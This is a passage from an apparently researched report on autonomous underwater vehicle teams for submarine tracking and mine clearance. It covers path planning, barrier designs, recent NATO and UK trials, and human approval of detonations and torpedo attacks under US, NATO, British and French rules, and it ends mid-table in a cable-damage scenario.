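One solution is for vehicles to plan their paths in turn, each taking account of the others' plans, as in *A distributed motion planning approach to cooperative underwater acoustic source tracking* (Tiranti, Wanderlingh and colleagues, 2025). This takes much less computing than planning jointly. With five headings at each of four steps, one vehicle has 625 possible paths, and four vehicles planning jointly have about 150 billion combinations. Planning in turn reduces that to 2,500 paths. The result may be worse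 than the best joint plan, and the method depends on the plans getting through the acoustic link.

The planner also rewards vehicles for getting closer to the submarine and for keeping the team's acoustic network connected. These aims can conflict, since good angles require the vehicles to spread out and messages get through more easily when they stay close. Someone has to weight these aims before launch, and that choice may shape the team's behaviour more than any order it receives later. Tiranti and colleagues tested the planner only in simulation, though they included the limits of acoustic communication. They note that most past sea trials kept the vehicles in a fixed formation, which guarantees some separation but makes the team clumsy when the submarine turns.

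### Looking one step ahead or several

The heading that gives the best measurement now can be a poor choice for the next hour. A towed line of hydrophones measures direction best when the target is at right angles to it, and poorly when the target is straight ahead or behind. Kemna and colleagues point out that an AUV trying to keep a stationary target at right angles would circle it, getting good bearings but never coming closer.

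In the example, suppose B is east of a stationary submarine. B travels in legs of 20 minutes, or 1.4 kilometres. If B steers across the line to the submarine, it gets one useful bearing per leg from 6 kilometres away. If it heads straight in for two legs, it gets no useful bearing on the way, but it can then turn and measure from 3.2 kilometres, where the sideways error is only 320 metres. The table gives the north–south error under each plan, ignoring small changes of range on the crossing legs.

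| Time | Stay at 6 km | Close in first |
|---|---|---|
| 20 minutes | 510 m | 1,000 m |
| 40 minutes | 390 m | 1,000 m |
| 60 minutes | 330 m | 300 m |
| 80 minutes | 290 m | 220 m |

Software that plans only one leg ahead would always stay at 6 kilometres, but with a four-leg plan it would close in, provided that A can maintain the track for the first 40 minutes.

Looking further ahead risks sending B to a place that the submarine has left, since a submarine moving at 5 knots covers 6 kilometres in those 40 minutes. To reduce this risk, planners work out several steps, carry out only the first, and then plan again with the latest track, a method called receding-horizon control. The number of steps is a compromise, because predictions get less reliable the further ahead they go.

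CMRE has used the method at sea. *A non-myopic, receding horizon control strategy for an AUV* (Ferri, Munafo and colleagues, 2014) describes an AUV that chose its headings to minimise the expected error in the target's position, and reports that this worked better than conventional preset tracks in the COLLAB13 sea trial. *An Autonomous Underwater Vehicle Data-Driven Control Strategy for Target Tracking* (Ferri, Munafo and LePage, 2018) develops the approach for receivers in a multistatic network. Both papers concern the movements of a single AUV, so they are stronger evidence for planning ahead than for coordination between vehicles.

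Before anyone has detected a submarine, the team has no track to improve, so it can keep a grid like those used in minehunting, showing the chance that each cell contains the target, and send vehicles to the cells where another look would add the most information. Faggiani and Ferri describe CMRE using such a grid in 2021 to locate a submarine in a distress exercise. In 2022, CMRE's network of fixed and mobile sensors rearranged itself during the mission to improve localisation, but Faggiani and Ferri's slides don't show how much more accurate the positions became.

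### Barriers, mobile networks and trailing vessels

A barrier is the easiest arrangement for slow vehicles because the submarine has to come to them. NATO's barrier project began with the "hold at risk" concept, in which sensors stay in place across a gap and detect anything that tries to cross, according to Naval News' *REPMUS 24 to Host Continued Testing of NATO ASW Barrier Concept*.

In a strait 30 kilometres wide, eight sensors that each detect a submarine within 2 kilometres would just cover the width if they were 4 kilometres apart, but a submarine passing midway between two of them would only touch the edge of their range. With ten sensors 3 kilometres apart, a submarine at 5 knots would be in range for at least 17 minutes. If a sensor in the middle failed, it would leave a gap 2 kilometres wide. If the sensors were AUVs rather than fixed, the two neighbours could close the gap in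 14 minutes by each moving 1 kilometre towards it.

Endurance is a bigger problem. If an AUV can run for seven hours, but spends an hour travelling each way and then eight hours recharging, it is on station for only a third of the time, so covering ten positions continuously takes 30 vehicles. Gliders and seabed sensors suit a barrier much better, even though gliders are slow and seabed sensors can't move. Catherine Warner, then director of CMRE, recommended uncrewed systems for specific missions like this and said they can't do everything a crewed submarine or aircraft can (Eckstein, 2020, *Maritime Autonomous Systems and the Future of ASW*).

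In a mobile network, quiet receivers move around a sound source on a ship or the seabed. This arrangement benefits most from information-driven movement, and it can go where a barrier can't. But a submarine at 5 knots crosses a network 10 kilometres wide in 65 minutes, and in that time an AUV at 2.3 knots moves 4.6 kilometres. The vehicles can improve their angles during the crossing, but they can't follow the submarine out of the area, so another group or a faster vessel has to take over the track.

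The US research agency DARPA developed the ASW Continuous Trail Unmanned Vessel (ACTUV) to follow quiet diesel-electric submarines. Marine Technology News' *Anti-Submarine Warfare* (2017) describes a USV about 40 metres long, and a programme that aimed for vessels able to cross thousands of kilometres and work for months with little supervision. The programme's ship, Sea Hunter, was launched in 2016 and passed to the US Office of Naval Research in 2018. There appears to be no public record of it trailing a submarine that was trying to escape, so its main legacy is in the design of large USVs.

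A faster USV has a better chance of finding a submarine again after losing contact. In ten minutes without contact, a submarine at 5 knots moves at most 1.5 kilometres from its last known position, and a 15-knot USV can cover 4.6 kilometres in the next ten minutes of searching. The USV can also use radio, so a person can supervise it throughout. However, a navy needs one vessel for each submarine, and a submarine's crew can easily tell when a ship is following closely and using active sonar. *Coordinated tracking and interception of an acoustic target using autonomous surface vehicles* studies a quieter version, in which surface craft track by passive sonar alone and use expected sound conditions to decide where to go.

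### The NATO barrier and the glider swarm

Scott explains in *NATO looks to enable an 'Internet of Things' for unmanned ASW* that NATO started its barrier project because of a shortage of crewed vessels for hunting submarines. The project tested separate components at the REPMUS exercise in 2022 and an early barrier in 2023. That barrier combined a field of sonobuoys with extra-large AUVs towing sonar arrays, and other AUVs acted as submarines. The Italian frigate *Carabiniere* practised working with the uncrewed systems.

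A conference presentation in March 2025 reported a successful demonstration of an autonomous multistatic barrier with active and passive sensors. According to UDT, vehicles from different countries used CATL, the shared language for jobs, for "automatic target prosecution". In ASW, prosecution means following up a contact, with anything from a closer look to an attack. The important step here is the automatic hand-over, like the one from MUSCLE to BIONDo in 2022.

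The published summary reports only success. It doesn't name the vehicles or the target, or give a detection rate, hand-over time or number of failed hand-overs. It also presents the high level of autonomy as demonstrating that the concept is robust when communications are limited. Autonomy may well help, but showing robustness would require results both with the links working and with them failing.

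In a separate trial at REPMUS in September 2025, eleven gliders, five Slocums and six SeaExplorers, used directional passive sensors to listen for a Gavia AUV. JASCO's *Underwater glider swarm demonstrates persistent maritime surveillance and ASW barrier operations* includes a map of the target positions that the gliders estimated in near real time on 11 September. JASCO, one of the companies that ran the trial, gives no position error or rate of missed detections. It calls the gliders coordinated but doesn't say whether any changed course in response to what another detected. If they kept to planned positions, the trial demonstrated shared sensing rather than coordinated movement.

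### COLD25

Marine Technology News reported that CMRE had been testing its network against submarines since 2011 but would not discuss the findings. CMRE also did not discuss the findings of its COLD25 trial with an Italian Navy submarine. Its published photographs of the trial show an AUV and a glider, but it doesn't list the full team.

The programme behind the COLD25 trial has a stated aim of improving cooperation between vehicles, but CMRE's *Emerging and Disruptive Technologies for Autonomous Anti-Submarine Warfare* doesn't report whether the vehicles moved in response to the submarine or how long they held contact. It quotes Rear Admiral Milazzo, head of the Italian submarine force, as saying that the trial allowed an assessment of new technologies in operationally relevant conditions, but his statement doesn't give the result. COLD25 therefore isn't public evidence that a robot team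 can follow a submarine.

### Atlantic Bastion

Atlantic Bastion is Britain's plan to connect ships, submarines, aircraft and uncrewed vessels to find submarines in the North Atlantic. It follows a plan for a mostly uncrewed force, which Naval News described in *UK sets out Project CABOT ambition to deploy autonomous ASW screen* (2025). When the Royal Navy launched the programme, it said that it and industry had committed £14 million to testing and development, and that the first equipment was due in the water in 2026.

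Over four months in early 2026, companies demonstrated equipment already on the market. The Royal Navy (2026) lists the equipment as seabed listening systems, USVs with towed arrays, drones carrying sonobuoys, underwater robots, gliders and acoustic floats. Navy Leaders' *Underwater Surveillance Tech To The Fore As Royal Navy Forges Ahead* names ACUA Ocean, Helsing and Zero USV among the firms. The navy called the demonstrations successful but published no results for any system.

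BAE Systems' *Full steam ahead* (2026) describes a drone that took off from the ship RV Triton in Portland, dropped two sonobuoys, returned and was ready to launch again in under 41 minutes. At that pace, one drone would need nearly three and a half hours to lay ten buoys and be ready to fly again. A submarine at 5 knots covers more than 6 kilometres in one 41-minute cycle, so the drone is better suited to laying a barrier in advance than to surrounding a moving contact. The ship stayed in port throughout, so launch and recovery in Atlantic weather remain untested.

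In the second part, a USV off Norway sent live sound data to a control centre in Aberdeen, while a site in Connecticut replayed data from an earlier USV mission. The team met the navy's target of turning data into usable reports in under an hour. That is fast enough to warn that something has crossed a barrier, but too slow to steer a team, because a submarine at 5 knots can travel about 9 kilometres in an hour. BAE Systems mentions no submarine or substitute target, so its figures measure the system's speed and not its ability to detect anything. The companies would own and operate the equipment, which raises separate legal questions.

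Of these demonstrations, the closest to coordination used SubSea Craft's MARS, a USV carrying software from the defence company Leonardo (2026). When one sensor detected a possible threat, the software could assign the best available sensor to investigate, with no human involved. Some scenarios were simulated and others ran on the water off Portsmouth, but Leonardo doesn't separate the two sets of results or report how often the software chose well. Redirecting a sensor is low-risk in itself, but the UK government's *UK unveils new undersea warfare technology to counter threat from Russia* describes Atlantic Bastion as part of a "digital targeting web" that also includes weapons.

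### When a vehicle loses contact

A vehicle can lose contact with the submarine, with the rest of the team, or with both. If it loses only the submarine, it can tell its teammates and they can move to search. The decision is harder when a vehicle still hears the submarine but can't reach anyone. It may lose the track if it leaves to report, but nobody else will know about the track if it stays. The operator has to choose before launch which it should do.

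| Response | Coverage | Stealth | Human control |
|---|---|---|---|
| Continue on the predicted track | Best chance of keeping the submarine, but may leave a gap elsewhere | Vehicle stays submerged | Only the limits set before launch apply, and the operator doesn't know where the vehicle is |
| Return to a default pattern | Gives up the pursuit but restores the barrier | Vehicle stays submerged, but an enemy can learn the pattern | Operator knows roughly where to find the vehicle |
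| Surface and report | Interrupts listening | Radio signals and the vehicle itself may give it away | Operator can give new orders while the vehicle is up |

Continuing makes sense only for a short time. If an AUV with a detection range of 2 kilometres is at the submarine's last known position, a submarine at 5 knots can be out of range in 13 minutes. After that, success depends on the submarine keeping its course. An AUV that has strayed 3 kilometres from its place in a barrier needs 42 minutes to return at 2.3 knots. If surfacing, reporting and diving again take 15 minutes, the submarine can travel 2.3 kilometres while the vehicle isn't listening properly.

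A reasonable default would be to continue for about ten minutes, then return to the pattern, and surface only to report a strong contact that nobody else is likely to have. In a barrier, the vehicle might return sooner because one gap can let a second submarine through. If two AUVs can still communicate with each other, it is better for one to keep listening while the other surfaces. This preserves the track and restores contact with the operator, but it exposes one vehicle and temporarily limits the track to bearings from one direction.

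## Human command over destroying a mine or attacking a submarine

People have the most reason to keep control of the decisions to set off a charge beside a suspected mine and to fire a torpedo at a suspected submarine, because an explosion cannot be undone. If a robot team only loses track of a submarine, it can search again.

### Authority, information and time

To control whether a mine is destroyed or a submarine is attacked, a person needs the authority to order or forbid the action, enough information to judge it, and enough time to do so. If any of these is missing, human approval is a formality. An officer who can forbid a detonation but sees only the label "mine, 93%" has little basis for disagreeing with the software.

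The head of a disposal team can hold the authority to order a detonation. The information for that decision includes a close image of the object and the positions of nearby cables, ships and divers. The decision is seldom urgent, because most mines stay in place and disposal can usually wait a day.

A torpedo attack is harder on all three counts. Authority to fire usually comes from higher up the chain of command. The person deciding needs to know whether the contact is a submarine, whose it is, where it is and what else is nearby. This information goes out of date quickly. A torpedo at 40 knots takes about six and a half minutes to cover 8 kilometres, and a submarine at 5 knots moves 1 kilometre in that time. If the last contact is ten minutes old when the crew fires, the submarine could be 2.5 kilometres from that position when the torpedo arrives. A homing torpedo then searches with its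 own sonar, so the crew has in effect approved an attack on whatever it finds there.

In a submarine hunt, an acoustic link may be good enough to send an order to fire but much too slow to send the evidence for it. At a range of 5 kilometres, a short request and a yes-or-no reply take about 9 seconds over standard JANUS. If half of all messages fail at random, ten attempts over a minute and a half give a 94% chance of an answer. But even a small sonar image takes nearly three hours to send. A disposal team can wait that long for a picture of a mine, or have the vehicle surface and send it by radio, but a commander hunting a submarine can't.

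Even a well-informed person can approve the wrong attack. Ramos (2026), in *We Shot the Wrong People*, recalls leading a US Army Ranger platoon in Afghanistan in 2009. Radio intercepts, snipers and a machine-gun team all seemed to confirm an enemy position, so Ramos authorised the platoon to fire. The platoon hit the wrong location, and two Rangers were wounded. Reports that agree are weaker evidence than they seem if they share a mistake, as when sonar tracks include the same contact twice.

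Ramos wants people to make lethal decisions in ground combat, but accepts that autonomous weapons may work in uncluttered places such as the open ocean. That may be true for radar tracking ships far from land, but it is too optimistic for sonar in shallow water, where clutter can produce dozens of false tracks.

### NATO doctrine and the missing captain

NATO's *Allied Joint Doctrine for Maritime Operations* (AJP-3.1, 2025) notes that submarines, aircraft and mine countermeasures vessels have limited communications, which can stop a commander from issuing new instructions for long periods. Naval commanders have traditionally dealt with this by giving the captain an aim, some limits and the authority to decide. A captain who sees that the situation has changed can then hold fire, even if the orders would allow an attack.

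An AUV out of contact follows its existing orders, with no officer able to direct it. Its software can check conditions anticipated before launch, such as a boundary or a minimum confidence level. But it can't be accountable for a decision as an officer can, and NATO treats authority, responsibility and accountability as parts of command. The commander who launches an armed AUV must therefore make some of the decisions that a captain would normally make on the spot, and must make them earlier and with less information.

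AJP-3.1 gives only general guidance on human command over these attacks. The 2025 edition added a discussion of maritime targeting, but none of its section headings concerns uncrewed systems, and it leaves tactics to separate manuals on anti-submarine warfare, mine warfare and submarine operations. One of its general principles applies directly. The number of units a commander can direct depends partly on the "ability to control the actions required". A commander who can supervise ten AUVs searching for mines may therefore be unable to supervise even two that are about to destroy mines.

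### Directive 3000.09

The United States has the most detailed public rules. The Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), or Directive 3000.09, requires autonomous and semi-autonomous weapons to let their commanders and operators apply "appropriate levels of human judgment" to any use of force. An autonomous weapon is one that can choose its own targets and attack them after someone has switched it on. A semi-autonomous weapon attacks only individual targets or specific groups of targets that an operator has selected.

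The directive doesn't require a human in the loop. The Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2026) says that US policy does not prohibit lethal autonomous weapons, contrary to some news reports. The phrase "appropriate levels" also has no agreed definition. According to Just Security's *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul*, a 2016 US statement described the phrase as deliberately flexible because the right level depends on the circumstances. This flexibility is sensible, since a ship defending itself against a missile has seconds to act while a disposal team has hours, but it also makes violations hard to prove.

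Other parts of the directive are more exact, requiring a weapon to complete an engagement within the time, area and other limits that its commander and operator intended. If it can't, it must stop or get more input from the operator. An armed AUV that is out of contact can't get that input, so it must stop.

Most autonomous weapons also need approval from three senior officials before formal development and again before the military fields them. The deputy defence secretary can waive this review in cases of urgent military need. Semi-autonomous weapons are exempt, and so are operator-supervised weapons that defend crewed ships or bases against sudden attacks by missiles or other equipment.

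A homing torpedo finds the submarine by itself after launch, but it can still count as semi-autonomous if the crew selected the submarine and used procedures that make the submarine likely to be the only target within reach when the torpedo starts searching. This condition is harder to meet when the crew fires at an old track in busy water.

Another difficulty arises when a weapon loses contact with its approved target. Just Security gives the example of a drone swarm sent against a particular group of tanks, which scatters before the drones arrive. The question is whether the drones may then hunt down single tanks that seem to have belonged to the group. Similarly, suppose an officer selects a submarine for attack, but an armed AUV loses contact with it and detects a submarine 20 minutes later. At 5 knots, the original submarine could be 3 kilometres from where it disappeared. If the software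 identifies the new contact as the same submarine, it has in effect selected the target. It would be safer for the officer's approval to lapse whenever the AUV loses track of the submarine.

President Trump ordered a revision in June 2026. The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026) gave the Pentagon 90 days, until 3 September, to issue an update and required yearly reviews after that. No revised text appears to be public as of early December, so the 2023 wording is the latest that outsiders can check.

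Congress may add firmer rules. The Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (2026) describes a draft defence bill that a Senate committee finished in June. The bill would require systems to allow supervision and intervention, give their controllers enough monitoring data, and keep records of how they selected targets. It would also create a database of failures and near misses. An AUV could easily keep the targeting records, but supervising any weapon that spends hours under water would be difficult.

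Practice may also fall short of the rules. NPR's *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows* (2026) describes a US Government Accountability Office survey of officials from ten military AI projects. Officials from three of the projects didn't know whether anyone would continuously monitor their system after deployment, although a 2021 Pentagon memo encourages it. The ten projects are a small sample of more than 300, some were at an early stage, and the article doesn't discuss naval systems separately. But leaving a sonar classifier unmonitored would be a serious problem, because its error rate can change as soon as it is used over a new seabed.

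### NATO, British and French principles

In 2021 NATO adopted six principles for the responsible use of AI: lawfulness, responsibility and accountability, explainability and traceability, reliability, governability, and the reduction of bias. Governability, which matters most for robot teams, means that people can detect unintended behaviour and respond, for example by switching a system off. Nobody can switch off an AUV that is out of acoustic range, so a navy would have to build the response into the vehicle beforehand, for example by fitting a weapon that makes itself safe when its permission expires.

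Britain's main instruction is JSP 936, which the Ministry of Defence issued in November 2024. It applies to AI across defence, including unarmed systems, and requires named senior people to take responsibility and teams to assess ethical risks. Since 2022, Britain has opposed weapons that identify, select and attack targets without "context-appropriate human involvement". People can exercise control by setting a weapon's limits in advance, so this involvement doesn't always require real-time supervision.

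France rejects fully autonomous weapons but may develop partially autonomous ones. Its defence ethics committee defined a fully autonomous weapon in 2021 as one that acts without any human command assessing the situation and can go beyond the framework people gave it, for example by changing its own rules for engaging targets. A partially autonomous weapon may identify and engage targets by itself, but only within limits that a human command has set.

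These definitions can put the same weapon in different classes. Suppose an armed AUV may attack any submarine in a fixed area for six hours and can't change those limits. It is autonomous under the US directive because no operator selects the individual submarine. France could classify it as partially autonomous because people chose the type of target, the area and the duration. Two allies could both promise to avoid "fully autonomous weapons" and still disagree about whether to launch this one. UN talks on autonomous weapons haven't settled on a definition.

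### When an unarmed robot supplies the target

Directive 3000.09 does not apply to unarmed platforms or to mines, among other things. The table shows what this probably means for several systems.

| System | Who or what selects the target | Position under Directive 3000.09 |
|---|---|---|
| Sonar AUV with no weapon | Nobody, but it may supply the track | Outside, as an unarmed platform |
| Homing torpedo from a frigate | The crew | Covered as semi-autonomous, with no senior review |
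| Armed AUV that chooses which submarine to attack | Software | Covered, with senior review |
| Disposal charge that an operator steers by cable | The operator | Probably outside, as a manually guided munition |
| Robot that chooses which mines to destroy | Software | Probably covered, with senior review |
| USV towing minesweeping gear | The mine's own trigger | Probably outside, as an unarmed platform |
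| Mine that launches a torpedo | The mine's sensors and software | Outside, if it counts as a mine |

The biggest gap concerns the sonar AUV. Suppose it mistakes a friendly submarine for an enemy one and sends the track to a frigate, whose captain orders an attack. The formal requirements may all look satisfied, because a person made the decision and the torpedo is semi-autonomous. But the captain relied on a symbol that software produced, and the senior review covers neither the AUV nor its software.

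Existing rules partly fill this gap. The directive requires weapon systems to use data sources that the relevant staff can understand and audit, and a navy could reasonably apply this to an AUV's track. JSP 936 and NATO's principles also cover the AUV, but more generally. CSIS's *Defining Autonomy* goes further and argues that software which combines sensor data and selects targets should itself count as a weapon system. In a letter about the planned revision, US senator Gallego (2026) asked how it would prevent friendly fire from targeting recommendations as well as from weapons.

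It would be more practical to apply weapons rules to specific uses of sonar AUVs than to every such vehicle, since the same vehicle might spend most of its time surveying the seabed. Before a navy lets crews fire based on a robot team's tracks, it should measure how often those tracks are false and how often they point to the wrong submarine.

### Contact grades, rules of engagement and allocated water

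Navies faced false contacts and friendly submarines long before they had robots. Allied navies grade how sure they are that a contact is a submarine:

| Grade | Meaning |
|---|---|
| Certain submarine (CERTSUB) | Someone has sighted the contact and positively identified it as a submarine |
| Probable submarine (PROBSUB) | Strong cumulative evidence points to a submarine |
| Possible submarine (POSSUB) | Some evidence points to a submarine, but not enough for "probable" |
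| Non-submarine (NONSUB) | Sighting or other good evidence shows that it is something else |

A submerged team with only sonar will struggle to grade a contact above "probable", because the top grade depends on a sighting. It can also reach "probable" too easily. Four AUVs that each heard the same noise from different directions provide cumulative evidence, but if only one detected the contact and shared its track with the others, the grade should stay at "possible". The grade doesn't show whose submarine it is.

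Rules of engagement state when a commander may use force, and they can make permission to attack depend on a contact's grade. For example, a fleet under attack might allow its captains to fire on a possible submarine close to an aircraft carrier, while a patrol in peacetime might allow only tracking unless a submarine shows that it is about to attack. Software can apply the parts of these rules that depend on distance or grade. Judging whether a submarine is about to attack is much harder, because opening a torpedo tube and turning towards a ship can have several explanations.

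Grades and rules don't prevent mistakes when people are nervous. In the Falklands War of 1982, British forces used many torpedoes and depth charges, with human approval, on contacts that weren't submarines, some of them probably whales. They never hit the *San Luis*, the Argentine submarine hunting the fleet. The mistakes mostly wasted weapons because no friendly submarine was there.

Water allocation separates friendly submarines from forces hunting enemy ones. A submarine operating authority assigns areas, and sometimes depths, to friendly submarines and tells other forces where they may not attack a submerged contact. Elsewhere, forces may attack more freely because no friendly submarine should be present. A submarine on a long journey can have a protected area that moves with it. NATO's Commander Submarines is the operating authority for submarines assigned to the alliance and is responsible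 for the safety of submarine operations.

Water allocation and other intelligence can help more than better recognition software. If software identifies the nationality of 95% of submarines correctly, but only one in five submarines in the area is hostile, about 17% of those it labels hostile will be friendly or neutral. If water allocation and other intelligence mean that nine in ten are hostile, that share falls to 0.6% with the same software.

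Robots make water allocation harder to use. A no-attack area that moves at 8 knots travels 89 kilometres in six hours, so an AUV that has been out of contact for that long may have completely outdated limits. The limits are also secret, and an enemy that captures an AUV carrying the planned movements of friendly submarines could learn where to find them. A navy could load only large, fixed no-attack areas into the vehicle, but these would also protect any enemy submarine inside them. These problems are a good reason to have an unarmed AUV report its contacts to a ship that holds the current allocation.

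### Whether someone must approve each detonation

The argument for letting robots destroy mines without a person approving each detonation rests on three premises: destroying a mine kills nobody because a mine is an object, the area is empty, and a mistake does little harm because blowing up a rock wastes only a charge. If all three hold, requiring approval each time slows the work for no benefit.

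A mine is an object, but the contact a robot acts on may not be a mine. An AUV lying on the seabed could resemble a cylindrical mine, and it could belong to an ally or to a neutral state that would treat its destruction as an attack. Other mine-like objects include gas bottles, sections of pipe and parts of wrecks, and some wrecks are war graves.

There are often other ships or people in the area, too. AJP-3.1 warns commanders to expect neutral ships, which can legally continue their own activities. At Hormuz, divers worked in the minefield at night, and an underwater blast can injure a diver from much farther away than it can damage a ship. A navy can close an area and check charts for cables, but it also has to allow for errors in the robot's position, which could reach 100 metres after six hours under water.

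A charge mistakenly set off beside a power or data cable could cut off electricity or communications for people on shore. Even correctly destroying a mine is a loss if the navy wanted to recover it to learn how it works or to prove who laid it.

Human approval, by contrast, takes very little time. In the earlier survey, software flagged 58 objects, 9 of them mines. Suppose a second vehicle inspects them all, correctly identifies 95% of the mines and mistakes 5% of the other objects for mines. It would place about 11 charges, two or three of them on harmless objects. If a person needs two minutes per case, approval would take 22 minutes, compared with 29 hours for the inspections. If that person rejects 70% of the mistakes, roughly the share of wrong advice that novices rejected in the vehicle-choice experiment, fewer than one mistaken detonation would remain on average.

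Requiring human approval is a burden mainly when the robot is out of communication and has to wait or surface. A navy can reduce this burden by separating approval from detonation. A robot could collect close images of ten contacts and surface once, and a person could approve destroying eight and refuse two. The robot could then dive again and destroy those eight. Each approval should expire after a set time, since divers or ships may arrive later, and it should apply only to the object in the image. If the robot finds something different at that position, it should stop.

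A drifting mine leaves less time for human approval, but usually enough. At 1 knot, a mine 500 metres from a ship takes about 16 minutes to reach it, and because the mine is at or near the surface, the vehicle can use radio. The case for unapproved detonation is strongest in a closed area with no cables, where the only people present are enemy forces shooting at any craft that surfaces. This supports letting a commander authorise an exception for a particular area and period, but it is a weak basis for a general rule.

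### Whether someone must approve each attack on a submarine

The case for having a person approve every attack on a submarine is that a mistake could kill many people or widen a war, because a submarine has a crew, may be friendly or neutral, and may carry nuclear weapons.

Some submarines have no crew. Navies now use very large autonomous underwater vehicles (AUVs), and AUVs acted as the submarines in NATO's 2023 barrier trial. But a sonar track rarely shows whether anyone is aboard, so a team has to assume that someone is until it has better evidence. Uncrewed submarines therefore barely weaken the premise that a submarine has people aboard.

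The risk of hitting a friendly or neutral submarine is high in a crowded sea in peacetime but may be very low in a wartime area that friendly submarines have left. This risk is therefore a strong reason to require human approval in some places and a weak one in others. The person approving an attack should also check the current water allocation, which may be more informative than another ten minutes of sonar.

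The risk of nuclear escalation arises in fewer cases but has the worst consequences. Sinking a submarine that carries ballistic missiles could look like the start of an attempt to destroy a country's nuclear forces. During the Cuban missile crisis of 1962, US ships dropped practice depth charges to make the Soviet submarine B-59 surface, without knowing that it carried a nuclear torpedo. People gave those orders, so human approval doesn't remove the danger. But a person can consider whether it is the wrong time to attack any submarine, even if the attack would satisfy the rule given to the software.

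Tracking a submarine can also escalate a crisis, even if no one fires. Nuclear powers put missiles on submarines because submarines are hard to find, so some would survive a first strike. A government that believes robots are following its missile submarines may fear losing them, and could attack the robots or put its forces on higher alert. Navies trailed each other's submarines throughout the Cold War without causing a nuclear war, so the risk from any single pursuit is probably small. A large automatic network that follows every submarine it detects would be a bigger change, especially if it uses active sonar that the crews can hear. A person should therefore decide whether to trail a suspected missile submarine, even with unarmed vehicles.

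The main objection to requiring human approval is that communication may fail. According to the Congressional Research Service, people expect autonomous weapons to be useful where communication links are poor or missing, and they are in most of the sea below the surface. If an armed AUV needs approval to attack but can't reach an operator, the submarine gets away and may later sink a ship. An enemy could also disarm a whole barrier by jamming its acoustic link.

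Navies can respond by keeping the weapons on crewed ships and aircraft. The robots then only have to report contacts, and the crew can check them with their own sensors before firing. A helicopter 100 kilometres away, flying at 250 kilometres an hour, would arrive in 24 minutes. By then, a submarine moving at 5 knots could be anywhere within 3.7 kilometres of its last known position, an area of 43 square kilometres. That area is manageable for a helicopter with its own sonar, and the search is easier if the AUVs keep contact.

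The alternative is an armed robot that can't fire without a link to a human operator. It would suit a USV, which can use radio, much better than an AUV. It also needs a definite rule that the robot must not fire if it gets no reply. Under a veto system, in which the robot attacks unless someone objects, a lost message would let the attack go ahead.

Neither solution works in places such as the approaches to an enemy naval base, where crewed ships and aircraft can't go and a robot can't communicate. Requiring human approval there means giving up some attacks, and a navy should accept that it may lose ships as a result. Otherwise, software could kill a crew on evidence that nobody has seen, when public trials haven't shown how often such software is wrong about a real submarine.

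### Minesweeping boats and the CAPTOR mine

Minesweeping cannot satisfy a rule that a person must approve every detonation, because the mine's own trigger sets it off and the USV's operator doesn't know beforehand whether a mine is there. Yet few people regard this as a loss of human control.

Approving each explosion mainly guards against blowing up a wreck or a parked AUV that has been mistaken for a mine. Sweeping is acceptable without that approval because the gear can set off a real mine but can't blow up these other objects. People still need to decide where and when to sweep, keep ships and divers away, and accept that an unknown mine may explode beside a cable. This reasoning supports approving sweeping by area rather than by explosion, but it doesn't extend to a minehunting robot that places charges on objects it has identified itself.

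The American CAPTOR mine, in service from about 1979 until the early 2000s, held a homing torpedo in a capsule moored in deep water. It detected submarines by sound and released the torpedo when one came within range, but did not attack surface ships. Nobody approved the individual attack, and once the mine was armed, nobody could check the latest intelligence before it fired. The US Navy has since worked on a similar weapon called Hammerhead.

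The moored CAPTOR mine functionally fits the US definition of an autonomous weapon because, once activated, it could select and engage a target without further intervention. But Directive 3000.09 excludes mines and doesn't define "mine." If CAPTOR's torpedo and similar software were put in a moving AUV, the weapon would need approval from senior officials before development and fielding, so whether the review applies could depend on whether the weapon is moored.

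A moored weapon is safer than an armed AUV in one respect, because it stays within a known area and the operating authority can keep friendly submarines out of that area for months. An armed AUV might stray or follow a submarine into protected water. But the mooring doesn't help identify a neutral submarine or make sinking a missile submarine any less dangerous. The people who lay the mine have authority and plenty of time, but their information may be weeks old when the mine fires.

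A navy that insists on human approval for every submarine attack can't consistently exempt a weapon like CAPTOR just because it is a mine. The navy could refuse to use such weapons, or allow them as an openly stated wartime exception. The exception should require senior review, a fixed area closed to friendly submarines, and a timer that disarms the weapon after a set number of days. Even then, the commander would be accepting the deaths of a crew before anyone had detected their submarine. Treaty law on mines sets separate limits.

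## Accountability and the law of the sea for robot teams

A commander who lays a torpedo mine or launches a robot team may have to answer for the result long after losing contact with it. Accountability can take four forms, each with its own test.

- **State responsibility** means that a government owes reparation when its conduct breaks an international obligation. The injured state need not show which person was at fault. In the Corfu Channel case of 1949, the International Court of Justice held Albania responsible for mines that killed 44 British sailors, although nobody proved who had laid them. Albania must have known about the mines, the court found, and had not warned the ships.
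- **Criminal responsibility** falls on individuals. War crimes generally require intent, so an honest accident isn't one. A commander can also be guilty of failing to prevent or punish crimes by subordinates.
- **Military discipline** covers negligence and disobedience. It can end an officer's career over conduct that no criminal court would punish.
- **The duty to explain** means giving a true account of what happened. NATO doctrine describes accountability as an obligation to answer for the use of delegated authority, but an officer owes that answer to a superior, not to the victim.

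### NATO's grades of command

In a multinational team, these duties depend partly on how much authority each officer has. NATO divides that authority into five grades.

| Grade | What it lets a commander do |
|---|---|
| Full command | Give any order, including on discipline and administration. Only a nation has this, over its own forces |
| Operational command | Assign missions, deploy and reassign units, and delegate control of them |
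| Operational control | Direct units in specific missions, usually limited by function, time or place |
| Tactical command | Assign tasks to units within a mission that a higher authority has set |
| Tactical control | Direct the local movements needed to carry out a task |

A country that lends a vehicle to NATO always keeps full command of it and can attach restrictions, called national caveats, to its use. According to NATO, these can concern rules of engagement, keeping a national group together, or the country's own reading of international law. A commander who delegates authority still keeps overall responsibility.

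The last two grades are easy to confuse when vehicles take tasks from a shared list. Under a strict reading, an officer with tactical control may tell a vehicle where to go during a task but may not give it a new one. Under CATL, the shared language for tasks, the officer can post a task and the vehicle can claim it, so it's unclear whether anyone assigned it. This would matter less with a crewed minehunter, because the captain could question the task. The order that sets up a robot team should specify whether posting a task counts as assigning it.

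### A damaged cable

Suppose states A and B are clearing mines together during a war. A owns an AUV that carries disposal charges, and an officer from B has tactical control of it. Under A's caveat, the vehicle may set off a charge only with the approval of an officer from A. The vehicle assigns itself a clearance job and destroys an object that turns out to be a piece of pipe lying against a data cable owned by N, a neutral state.

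| Time | Event | Who could have stopped it | Record |
|---|---|---|---|
| 06:00 | A's planner loads a no-blast zone reaching 50 metres either side of the cable, and A launches the vehicle | The planner, or the officer who approved the plan | Mission file and approval |
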